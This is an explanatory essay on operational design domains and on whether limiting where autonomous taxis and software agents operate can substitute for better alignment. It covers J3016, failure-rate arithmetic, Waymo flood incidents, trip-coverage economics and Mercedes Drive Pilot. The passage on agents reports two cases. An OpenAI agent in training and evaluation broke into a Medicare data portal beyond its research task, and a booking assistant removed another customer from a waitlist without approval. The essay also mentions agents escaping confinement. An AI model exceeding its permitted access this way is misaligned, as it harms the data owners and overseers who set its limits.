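# Commercial pressure to widen the operating scope of autonomous systems

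## Operating limits and what they are meant to replace

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step. Most of those in commercial use work under limits on where they may go and what they may do. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers on city streets in California, but since 11 November 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles has barred them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). A software agent on an office computer may have permission to edit the files in one folder but no access to email. The taxi can reach freeway speed, and the model behind the agent can write a good email, but somebody has decided that they should not use freeways or send email, at least for now.

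Engineers can make a system safer by improving its judgment until it can handle any conditions, or by confining it to conditions it already handles well. Confinement is usually quicker and easier for an outsider to check, but much of the potential revenue tends to come from work outside the limits. For example, airport rides often use freeways, where a robotaxi may not be allowed to drive, and an assistant that cannot send email leaves the last step of many office jobs to a person. It is therefore unclear whether confinement can replace better judgment or only postpones the need for it.

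### What a limit consists of

A system's operating scope is everything it may do once deployed: where, under what conditions, with what tools, for how long and for whom. A taxi operates on a set of streets, under conditions that include weather and time of day, and its users might be company employees at first and the paying public later. The office agent works in a folder, and its possible actions depend on which tools the operator has connected. Duration is easy to overlook, but an agent that may run all night has a wider scope than one with the same tools that must stop and report after ten minutes, because it can get much further into a mistake before anyone checks.

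The car industry has the most developed vocabulary for place and conditions. Its central term is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a driving system is designed to work in. The definition comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. ISO 34501, the international vocabulary for testing such systems, has almost the same wording, which Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) quote in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*.

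J3016 illustrates the operational design domain (ODD) with examples. One vehicle operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another, a truck, carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route and only in daylight. All the conditions must hold at once, so the same truck on the same route after dark is outside its ODD.

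The sea port in that example has a geofence around it, a mapped boundary that a system's software will not cross or will not work beyond. A geofence is probably the simplest part of an ODD to enforce, since the software only has to compare the vehicle's position with a map. Fog and faded lane markings are harder because they come and go inside the fence, and the system has to detect them with its own sensors. SAE International accepts that a short stretch of missing lane lines need not count as leaving the ODD, and it leaves the driving system to determine when conditions have become bad enough to stop. Keeping to the limit therefore depends partly on the same judgment that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

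*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025), which proposes extending the ODD concept to farm machinery, describes two ways of writing an ODD. A restrictive definition excludes whatever is not on the list, while a permissive one includes it. The difference matters in situations unlike those a system was trained and tested on, because a permissive definition places a hazard that nobody thought of inside the limits by default.

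Limits on software agents can also be restrictive or permissive. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-support agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot reach the internet or run arbitrary code. That agent works under a restrictive limit, while a general-purpose agent that can use a computer freely except for a list of banned commands works under a permissive one.

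### Who is responsible, and what happens at the edge

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, three of which matter here. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the human driver watches the road throughout and remains responsible for the drive. At Level 3 the system does all the driving inside its ODD. A person need not watch the road but is responsible for taking over when the system requests it or when something evidently breaks. At Level 4 the system is responsible for all the driving inside its ODD, including stopping the vehicle safely if it cannot go on, and anyone aboard is a passenger. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. SAE International separates these technical roles from legal ones. The roles reflect what the designers expect of each party, regardless of how well it performs.

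A driving system cannot simply switch off at speed when the car reaches the edge of its ODD. Whenever it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a safe state such as being parked off the road. J3016 is fairly lenient about what qualifies, and a stop in the vehicle's current path of travel may be enough, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this makes the idea circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, then every system that can stop at all achieves it, and Level 3 becomes indistinguishable from Level 4. The post proposes separating the stop a system can attain from the stop one should expect, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. Suppose a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder. Stopping in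 a live lane may now be the best it can do, but the shoulder was available, so the driving system has still failed. This distinction seems right, and it applies to operating limits in general, because an instruction to stop outside certain conditions is no safer than the stop itself. Software agents can often halt with little harm, though one that halts halfway through moving a company's records can leave them in disarray.

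### Tools, agents and alignment

A tool AI gives information or plans and leaves every action to a person, while an agent takes actions itself, over many steps, toward a goal that someone has given it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that can execute them on its own, for millions of dollars. Both programs could use the same underlying model. Restricting a system to being a tool AI is about the tightest limit an operator can put on its actions, and some writers have argued for building only tool AI.

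Alignment here means how reliably a system does what the people it serves and affects would want, including in situations nobody foresaw. It differs from safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes AI developers for conflating the two and so presenting systems that meet their intent as safe. Safety engineers start from the harm a system may do to others, and a system can do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. The definition used here meets part of that objection by counting the people a system affects, not only its customers. Khlaaf's distinction also helps explain the appeal of operating limits, because keeping a car off the freeway prevents freeway crashes even if its driving decisions are poor.

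### Capability, permission and surroundings

Discussions of autonomy often mix up how capable a system is, how much it may do without asking, and how varied its surroundings are, but a system can rank high on one and low on another. Driverless people movers have run at airports for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers, and they count as Level 4 because no human stands by to take over. A Level 3 car on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is less independent because it has a human to fall back on, yet SAE International notes that it needs much more technical ability than the people mover.

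Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a similar distinction for AI in general, with scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy, effect on the world ("efficacy"), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has mastered its game but scores only 1 for efficacy because it acts only on a simulated board. A Waymo taxi scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality because all it does is drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, scores 3 for both when connected to tools. The generality scale covers the range of tasks a system can perform but not the variety of its surroundings, so the taxi scores low even though it can encounter almost anything on a city street.

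An environment limit restricts the surroundings in which a system may operate without changing how the system behaves there. For a software agent, the surroundings are the files, accounts and tools it can reach, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model's profile can vary hugely with them. Because environment limits leave the system itself unchanged, they are easy to impose and to lift. An operator can lift one by supplying a new map or granting an extra permission, even though the system's judgment has not improved.

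### The substitution claim

The substitution claim is that restricting where a system works can replace aligning it better. The best argument for it concerns testing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and engineers speak of a "billion-miles" problem because proving safety by road testing alone would require enormous distances. Skoglund and colleagues expect that a clearly specified ODD can substantially reduce the physical testing a developer needs, because it gives both the developer and the safety assessor a bounded set of conditions to work through.

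Khlaaf extends the argument to AI systems of every kind. Most audits of general-purpose models examine the model's properties without considering where it will be used, which makes the risk impossible to assess because there are too many possible uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and they have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for all purposes. Khlaaf proposes that assessors of AI systems likewise specify the application, users and data first, then assess each intended use separately.

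All this gives good reason to draw limits. For limits to replace alignment, though, four premises have to be true together:

1. *Inside its limits the system behaves acceptably.* This could fail if a taxi that never leaves its permitted streets drives into a trench that a road crew dug in one of them that morning.
2. *The limits can be drawn and kept.* This could fail if an agent without an email tool may still run scripts in its folder, and one of the scripts sends the message.
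3. *The operator can live on the value inside them.* This could fail if a taxi company confined to a few neighbourhoods never earns enough to pay for its cars.
4. *The limits widen no faster than the evidence of safety.* This could fail if a company opens freeway service because a rival has, on the strength of test miles driven mostly in town.

Premise 1 does not follow from having an ODD, even a carefully written one. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, observe that an ODD specifies where a system may operate but not what it must demonstrably do there. They add 21 behaviours for highways, cities and freight hubs, each of which needs its own conditions and pass criteria. On their account, "can change lanes" is too vague to test, but a lane change in rain at 105 kilometres per hour with a target gap of two seconds is specific enough. A narrower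 ODD requires fewer such tests, but it still requires some.

A developer can gather evidence on premises 1 and 2 before launch, but track testing cannot settle premises 3 and 4, which concern what the operator will do after launch under pressure from investors and competitors. Premises 3 and 4 are also connected, because a company that cannot earn enough within its limits has a reason to widen them before it has the evidence to justify doing so. The usual answer is staged widening, in which the operator enlarges the operating scope in steps, each conditional on evidence from the one before. This protects people only as long as someone is prepared to stop when the evidence from a step is poor.

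J3016, the engineering standard, acknowledges in a footnote that an ODD may reflect business considerations such as "revenue potential", with no technical reason behind it. In many cases this is harmless, as when a company leaves out a town with too few riders to be worth mapping, but the same kind of consideration can also lead a company to widen its ODD.

For very capable AI, whether operating limits last affects how much alignment work has to come before deployment. If they last, developers of the first such systems can start with judgment that is trustworthy enough for a narrow, well-tested set of tasks, and do the remaining work while the systems are earning revenue. If limits tend to disappear within a year or two of launch, those systems or their close successors will operate in open conditions that their judgment hasn't been prepared for. Most of the alignment work would then have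 to come before the first deployment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard full autonomy as undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are also robustly aligned and significantly limited. They mention the concern among safety researchers that a highly capable agent might escape its confinement, which would be a failure of premise 2. This risk has no real equivalent for taxis, which do not search for gaps in their geofences. A taxi company also begins with a few streets and adds more, whereas a general-purpose model goes on sale with no ODD, so anyone who wants to limit it has to take something away from customers who bought it for its breadth.

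## What a restricted system still has to judge for itself

A limit on a system's surroundings can reduce risk in two ways. It makes unfamiliar situations rarer, as when a taxi company keeps its cars off mountain roads. It also caps the damage when the system handles a situation badly, as when an airline's support agent can refund a ticket but cannot touch the company's other accounts. Many limits do both. A car that never exceeds 25 miles per hour avoids the hazards of fast traffic, and if it hits something, it has about a seventh of the kinetic energy it would have had at 65.

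Premise 1 is that the system behaves acceptably inside its limits, and premise 2 is that the limits hold. Whether they are true depends largely on how much novelty remains inside the limits, how bad the worst mistake there can be, and whether anything detects when the system has left them.

### Making surprises rarer

The numbers in this example are invented. A system fails once per million familiar situations and once per thousand unfamiliar ones. Its overall failure rate is the familiar share of situations times one in a million, plus the unfamiliar share times one in a thousand. Per million situations, with rounding, that gives:

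| Unfamiliar share | Failures in familiar situations | Failures in unfamiliar situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

When one situation in a hundred is unfamiliar, unfamiliar situations cause about 91% of the failures. At one in a thousand, familiar and unfamiliar situations cause equal numbers of failures, and at one in ten thousand, familiar situations cause most of them.

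An operator who restricts a system so that unfamiliar situations fall from 1% to 0.1% of all situations eliminates about four-fifths of all failures. Better judgment could achieve the same reduction. If unfamiliar situations stayed at 1% but the system failed in only one per ten thousand of them, the failure total would again be 2.0. The substitution claim is true in this arithmetic because only the product of the share of unfamiliar situations and the failure rate in them affects the total.

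Further cuts in novelty help less, though. Another tenfold cut lowers the total from 2.0 to 1.1, and no cut can lower it below about 1.0, because the remaining failures happen in ordinary conditions. The gain also lasts only while the limit stays in place. An operator who lets novelty rise from 0.01% back to 1% gets ten times as many failures from the same system.

The table counts all failures as equal, which makes narrow limits look better than they are. If a failure in an unfamiliar situation does a hundred times the damage of a familiar one, unfamiliar situations account for about 91% of the harm even when they make up 0.01% of all situations. Testing may not reveal this to the operator. At that share, the system fails in an unfamiliar situation once in every ten million situations overall, so a trial of one million would most likely show no such failure.

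### Capping the damage

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an extreme version of the damage cap in *low stakes alignment*. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. Unfamiliar situations are then tolerable. The system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but each mistake does little damage, so the total is still small by the time its developers have retrained it on the new cases.

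Christiano's goal is for the system to lose, over T decisions, no more than a constant multiple of ρk√T compared with an aligned one. Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up. The product ρk is roughly the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it. Suppose the airline caps refunds at $200 and corrects its agent after every 500 refunds. Then ρk is $100,000, and the airline can decide whether it could bear that loss. A hundred times as many decisions raise the bound only tenfold, so the average loss allowed per decision shrinks over time. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for a simple class of learning problems, those with convex losses. Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

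This is probably the best theoretical support for the substitution claim, but it covers only part of alignment. Christiano divides the problem roughly into low-stakes alignment and handling catastrophes, and a damage cap addresses only the second. Developers still need a training objective that marks bad decisions as bad. A refund agent that favoured whoever complained most would keep every refund under $200, and retraining would not help if nobody saw anything wrong with its refunds. Christiano accepts that a world with only small decisions could still be very dangerous, because it could deteriorate in many small steps that people did not understand.

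Cars do not meet the condition in any case, because one bad decision by a taxi can kill somebody, and that is not a small loss however often the system is retrained. Lower speeds help, but on ordinary streets a taxi company has to rely mostly on making surprises rare.

### Novelty inside the boundary

How rare dangerous surprises can become depends on how many kinds there are. Koopman (2018), an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compared two possibilities in slides for a NASA workshop. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles.

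If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the car encounters every kind about ten times in testing, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the car encounters only 1% of them, and fixing those improves the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. The developer sees about a thousand surprises either way, so it would have to check whether they repeat to know whether the problem is nearly solved or almost unchanged.

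Engineers call the many-kinds case a heavy tail. Each event is very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined risk matters. An operational design domain (ODD) can exclude many of these events. Suppose it excludes nine-tenths of the 100,000 kinds and the others stay as rare as before. The car now meets a surprise once every ten million miles, which is an improvement. But a billion miles of testing still reveals only about 1% of the remaining kinds, so the developer can't eliminate the rest through testing. Premise 1 may still hold, but only if the remaining risk was acceptable to begin with.

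Some surprises also arise from ordinary things that operating limits can't exclude. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a stop sign with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set includes signs, poles and pedestrians, and no restriction on streets, hours or weather keeps this combination of them out of a city.

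Koopman counts anything the training data underrepresents as an edge case, however common it seems to people. Koopman's team examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its makers had not trained it in rain or near construction. A limit based on what people find unusual would have missed this weakness.

Streets also change after the operator has approved them. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) consider a driverless truck that travels mainly on highways between freight hubs. They identify the major difficulty as temporary changes such as roadworks and accidents, where cones replace lane markings or a person holding a sign overrules the posted signs. Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving, and he and Walter favour remote driving for these cases, but they still seem right about the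 difficulty.

Koopman acknowledges that human drivers also meet things they have never seen before. They often sense that something is wrong and slow down while they work out what to do. Premise 1 requires a system to do something comparable inside its limits, often enough to keep the remaining risk acceptable.

### A flooded road in Texas

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio (Quartz, 2026) with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. According to the recall report that Waymo submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator in May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, those in Waymo's driverless-capable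 vehicles.

The car had noticed the water, and its main problem was that it lacked the right response. Shinde and colleagues set out to fill this gap in ODDs with a list of behaviours. They would specify each behaviour by what triggers it, when it begins and ends, what the car has to detect, how to measure success, and how all this changes with conditions such as rain. For a flooded lane, that would mean deciding in advance how much water should make the car stop or turn back. None of their 21 behaviours covers standing water. They call the list illustrative and incomplete, and it is hard to see how any such list could be complete, given Koopman's tail.

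Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the limits. According to the filing, it modified the "approved scope of operation", using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed. This was a sensible emergency measure that applied the substitution claim directly, using a tighter limit in place of a response that the car did not yet have.

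A month later the limit failed in Atlanta. Waymo told the local newspaper AJC (2026) that streets flooded on 20 May before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory. Such alerts are only one of the company's inputs, but the others did not keep the cars away either. AJC videographer Rachael Knudsen's usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because the Waymo taxi got stuck three times. The first time, it had pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then, under a bridge, took the lane with more water while cars in the other lane were getting through.

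Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that the water held up "a handful" of others, so the damage was modest. It suspended service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston; San Antonio had been without service since late April. The church car park is perhaps the most instructive detail, because pulling over was the car's way to reach a minimal risk condition, and it required the same judgment about water that the car lacked on the road. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, a case where a limit based on the weather would not help.

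### Noticing the edge

A rule against driving on flooded roads works only if something recognises a flooded road in time. Forecasts and maps can be used to close roads beforehand, but some of the closed roads will stay dry and some of the open ones will flood. The vehicle or a remote observer has to detect the floods on roads left open.

Robotaxi companies use remote assistants whom the car can contact when it is unsure. Koopman considers them essential outside very tight operating limits. But the car has to detect when it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in the situations its training did not cover, so the car may not call an assistant when it should.

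Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, point out that a detector that raises an alarm when inputs look unlike the system's training data does not settle whether the system is inside its ODD. A taxi may meet a carnival parade and still be within its limits, because it is on a permitted street at a permitted hour. It may also drive down an ordinary-looking street that the operator has closed to it. A monitor needs to check the state of the world against the limits, and it can only use its own estimate of that state.

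The limits are also difficult to draw, because experts usually write the ODD early in development, before anyone has much experience of the system. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive it afterwards from recorded conditions, and test the method on synthetic data and an aviation case. Each recorded condition is a point in a space of measurements such as speed or altitude. The method gives every new condition an affinity to each recorded point, which is close to 1 if the two are nearly the same and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines the affinities into a score, so that a condition with affinity 0.5 to each of two points scores 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. Conditions that score above a chosen threshold are inside the ODD. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks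 the reach of the recorded points responsible until the score is low enough.

The method of Christensen and colleagues handles gaps better than a single boundary around all the data. Koopman mentions a car trained on dry roads and wet roads but never on damp ones. A single boundary around both groups would include damp roads, whereas their method can leave them out. But it can't help with a condition that nobody measured. If water depth is not among the measurements, a flooded road and a dry one may be the same point in the data.

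Christensen and colleagues use a fixed formula rather than a neural network to find the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). They write that a learned detector would bring its own training and assurance problem and "would itself require another ODD". The formula avoids this, but somebody still has to choose the measurements and sort the recorded conditions into inside and outside. The researchers also say that an ODD can only approximate the real conditions.

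A vehicle needs some competence even to stay within a geofence. Shinde and colleagues list this among the behaviours that a vehicle in a freight hub must demonstrate. Premise 2 is therefore a matter of degree. An operator can enforce a limit about as reliably as the system, or whatever monitors it, can detect which side of the limit the system is on.

### Whether a software agent can have an ODD

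Khlaaf has proposed extending ODDs from cars to AI systems in general, and some industries have begun to try this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines an agent's ODD by its use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. It gives a preliminary list of 52 candidate use cases in nine lines of business, from payments to insurance.

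A definition of this kind specifies what the agent is for, and the agent should halt, refuse or escalate when it recognises a request or situation outside its assessed domain. A market research agent, for instance, should refuse instructions to act on margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money. If the agent has access to the margin system, this limit depends on its judgment, but without access the limit holds even if the agent fails to recognise that the request is outside its domain. Withholding access works like a geofence, while an instruction to stay on topic is more like a rule against driving in fog, because the system has to recognise when the rule applies.

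Bensalem and colleagues describe a fuller design for agents built on language models. Their example is a robot that visits patients' rooms on a caregiver's instructions. One layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent and the rules, another checks whether current conditions are within the ODD, and a third controls movement. If Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, the ODD layer blocks that visit. If a corridor is dim but still within limits, the robot goes through slowly. The ODD layer also sets which tools the robot may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint.

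The guarantees are probabilistic. If each of the three layers works 99% of the time, all three work at once at least 97% of the time, because their combined failure rate is at most 3%. Whether 97% is enough depends on what happens in the other 3%, so the damage cap still matters. The paper also concedes that the guarantees may weaken when conditions drift from those for which the ODD was certified, and it leaves that problem open.

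A hospital or care home can keep track of which rooms are closed to its robot, but an agent that reads web pages has no comparable record to rely on. Permission to read the web may appear as a single entry in a list of tools, but it exposes the agent to anything people have put online, including text written to mislead it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* explains that whatever a tool returns becomes part of the input that determines the agent's next action. A taxi company can drive its streets before it opens them to passengers, but nobody can read the whole web in advance, and a page can change at any time.

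A breach in Australia illustrates how little a task description can constrain an agent. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

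The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing a very large number of past training and evaluation runs. It notified the responsible agency on 10 September. Apparently, nobody who could have acted on the breach knew for almost eight weeks that the agent had gone beyond what it was allowed to do.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the access happened during internal training and evaluation. According to Information Age, the agent also lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The breach is therefore poor evidence of how often a commercial product would do the same, but it suggests that giving an agent a modest task doesn't ensure it will stay away from sensitive systems. Research on medical spending seems to involve only reading and arithmetic, so a person setting limits for it might not have thought to mention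 government servers.

Ordinary users have encountered smaller versions of this problem. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, discusses news reports of an AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes. The assistant booked them further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. The user had not explicitly approved this. Losing a place in a gym class does little harm, but the same permission to change bookings would be more worrying at a hospital. Permission prompts, which coding agents often use before risky steps, can catch such actions if the person reading them understands what they are approving.

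An agent can have an ODD in the sense of a written list of tasks, tools, data and users, and the list is worth having. But once one of the tools can access the web, the list no longer gives testers a bounded set of conditions to work through, which was the main attraction of an ODD. Bensalem and colleagues reach a similar view by considering failures rather than operating conditions. They argue that the possible failures of language-model agents are open-ended, so nobody can list them at design time, and that testing alone cannot give the assurance that safety-critical uses demand.

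### Domains that are closed enough

Autonomous systems can do plenty of useful work in places where little unexpected happens. For example, a warehouse robot moves shelves behind a locked door. A database assistant chooses among twenty queries that an engineer has written and checked, and it can run nothing else.

The warehouse is a closed environment mostly because its owner decides who and what comes in. The owner can adapt the surroundings to the robot by keeping visitors out, painting floor markings, and banning ladders from the aisles. Stopping usually does little harm, since a stationary robot delays some orders but doesn't block a public road. The database assistant is closed because it can take only a few actions, and if every query only reads data, somebody can work out the worst result of each one beforehand. The database is then safe, but the assistant can still mislead the people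 who rely on its answers by misunderstanding a question and running the wrong query.

Some systems fall between the warehouse and the city street. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, study one that takes over a car at a drop-off area and parks it. They express its limits as numbers that sensors can check while it drives: light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, visibility in fog, and speed. Software combines these readings with evidence about the car's object detector to estimate how far to trust it at that moment. Yet pedestrians walk through car parks, and one hazard the paper analyses is a person hidden behind an object. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also expect simulations to reveal cases where the car fails even though every reading is within bounds, and they use those cases to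 tighten the bounds.

Restricting where a vehicle operates does not provide the tests it needs, either. Shinde and colleagues find almost no published benchmarks for vehicles in freight hubs, even though hubs are slow, geofenced and subject to the operator's own rules. They consider hubs underspecified compared with highways and cities. The lack of benchmarks seems due to neglect more than impossibility, since a hub should have far fewer things to test.

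A sufficiently closed domain may not need an AI agent. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends such agents for open-ended factory work, where the cases can't all be listed beforehand. For simple, repetitive tasks with few scenarios, it finds that conventional controllers with fixed rules are still more efficient and reliable. There are exceptions, such as a parking system that needs a neural network to detect pedestrians in an otherwise orderly place. In general, though, the easier it is to list everything that can happen in a domain, the less an operator gains by paying for a system that can handle unlisted cases.

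## What a narrow scope costs the operator

Premise 3 is that the operator can earn enough within its limits to stay in business. A limit that rules out a tenth of a city, or a tenth of what an agent might do, often costs more than a tenth of the revenue, because customers pay for whole trips and finished tasks, and one forbidden part can make the rest useless to them.

### Trips with two ends

Suppose a share p of a city's trips start inside a taxi company's service area, and the same share end inside it. The company can serve a trip only if it both starts and ends there. If starting points and destinations are independent of each other, the company can serve p² of all trips.

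| Share of trip ends inside (p) | Share of trips served (p²) | Gain from the last 0.1 of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 9 points |
| 0.6 | 36% | 11 points |
| 0.7 | 49% | 13 points |
| 0.8 | 64% | 15 points |
| 0.9 | 81% | 17 points |
| 1.0 | 100% | 19 points |

A company that covers half the trip ends can serve only a quarter of the trips. Each widening is also worth more than the last, because a new district brings in trips to and from every district the company already serves. In this model, a company with 80% of the trip ends has more to gain from the next 10 percentage points than it had from any earlier 10.

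Real trips are not independent in this way, because people shop, eat and go to school near home. A small area therefore covers more trips than the formula predicts. Suppose half of all trips stay within one neighbourhood, which is either wholly inside or wholly outside the area, while the other half follow the formula. The company then serves 0.5p + 0.5p² of all trips, which is 37.5% when p is 0.5. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 now adds 10.5 points and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 13.5, so the gains still grow, but more slowly.

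Operators also start where trips are densest, which can reverse the result. In a hypothetical city, the first 50 square miles hold half of the trip ends, the next 50 hold a fifth and the 50 after that hold a tenth. By the p² formula, the first area serves 25% of trips, the second adds 24 percentage points and the third adds 15. If each area costs about as much to map and test, the company may eventually decide that another suburb isn't worth adding, and it could then keep the boundary for purely commercial reasons. The pressure to widen is therefore probably strongest in the early and middle stages, when busy districts are still outside the boundary.

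### Tasks with many steps

Both ends of a trip must be inside the limits, but an office task may have dozens of steps that must all be permitted. If a task takes k steps, and each one independently falls within the agent's permissions with probability p, the agent can finish a share p^k of such tasks alone. For ten-step tasks, that share is 35% when p is 0.9, 60% when p is 0.95 and 90% when p is 0.99. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore lets the agent finish about 50% more of these tasks alone, though the operator may see the change as granting a few minor permissions.

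As models become capable of longer work, unchanged permissions will block a larger share of what they could do. If the permissions allow each step with probability p = 0.99, an agent can finish only 37% of hundred-step tasks. To bring that back up to 90%, the operator would have to raise p to about 0.999.

This model overstates how many tasks a narrow scope blocks, because forbidden steps tend to cluster. Some tasks need email several times and others never need it. A bookkeeping firm might find that most of its work stays inside one accounting program, and it could give the agent those tasks and keep the rest for its staff. A blocked step may also only interrupt a task, since the agent can write a message and leave a person to send it. The interruption matters more when nobody is there. An agent that stops for approval at two in the morning does nothing until the office opens, and avoiding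 that delay is part of the appeal of coding agents that run without asking.

### What it costs to avoid the freeway

A limit can also reduce the value of trips the company can still serve. In 2023 a YouTuber called Lorraine raced a Waymo taxi against a Tesla across the newly enlarged Phoenix service area. The Tesla took Interstate 10 and covered the 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo, which had to stay off freeways, took nearly 55 (Lee, 2025, *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*).

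Both ends of that trip were inside the limits, so the p² model would count it as served, but the passenger spent twice as long in the car. Ignoring pick-up time, a taxi can make about 2.3 such trips an hour by freeway and 1.1 on surface streets. Unless riders pay extra for the slower trip, the car earns less than half as much per hour while costing about the same to own. A single race is weak evidence about the average trip, and a long journey beside a freeway is close to the worst case for Waymo. Lee considers the lack of freeway service a huge handicap in sprawling cities such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta, and notes that it slowed many trips even in San Francisco.

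Waymo opened freeways to some of its public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Its announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, promises more "convenient and efficient" trips but gives no figure for the time saved. Telematics Wire's *Waymo Robotaxis hit highways in United States* (2025) cites a company estimate that freeways cut travel time by up to 50% in some cases, and *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* gives the same figure for the Bay Area. That is close to the gap in the Phoenix race, but it is a maximum, and the app chooses a freeway only when it would be substantially faster. For Lee, freeway access turned the service from a novelty into a serious rival to Uber and Lyft. If that is right, Waymo lost much of its ability to compete with them, as well as some convenient routes, when California barred it from freeways a year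 later.

### Carmakers give up eyes-off driving

Private cars are a more direct test of premise 3. For a few years, buyers could pay for a tightly limited Level 3 system, which let them look away from the road until they had to take over. Mercedes and BMW sold such systems, and Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, announced one. By the spring of 2026, all three had backed out.

Mercedes was first to market with its system, Drive Pilot. German regulators approved it at the end of 2021, and US sales began in December 2023, only in California and Nevada (Fortune, 2024). The California DMV (2023) permit limited it to designated highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour, and excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. According to Fortune, the system also needed heavy traffic to work. To be able to stop watching the road under these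 conditions, buyers needed a car with the right hardware and a subscription, which Mercedes-Benz (2023) priced from $2,500.

The German version of Drive Pilot became considerably more useful. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), it could now run at up to 95 kilometres per hour (59 mph) in flowing traffic, under certain conditions, anywhere on the 13,191-kilometre Autobahn network. The price still started at €5,950, and existing owners got the update free. This kind of staged widening did not save the product, although it is supposed to make narrow systems viable. In January 2026, about a year after the faster version was due to go on sale, it emerged that the revised S-Class, the company's flagship saloon, would not have Drive Pilot.

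The company has given several accounts of its reasons, which agree that the system offered customers too little but differ about the future. In *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Dnistran quotes a spokesperson, Tobias Mueller, as saying that Mercedes did not want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers when a better one was two or three years away. In June 2026, Georges Massing of Mercedes told Dickmann (2026) that feedback had been very positive but customers wanted the system to offer more. Massing insisted that Level 3 would return, usable up to 130 kilometres per hour and in more kinds of weather.

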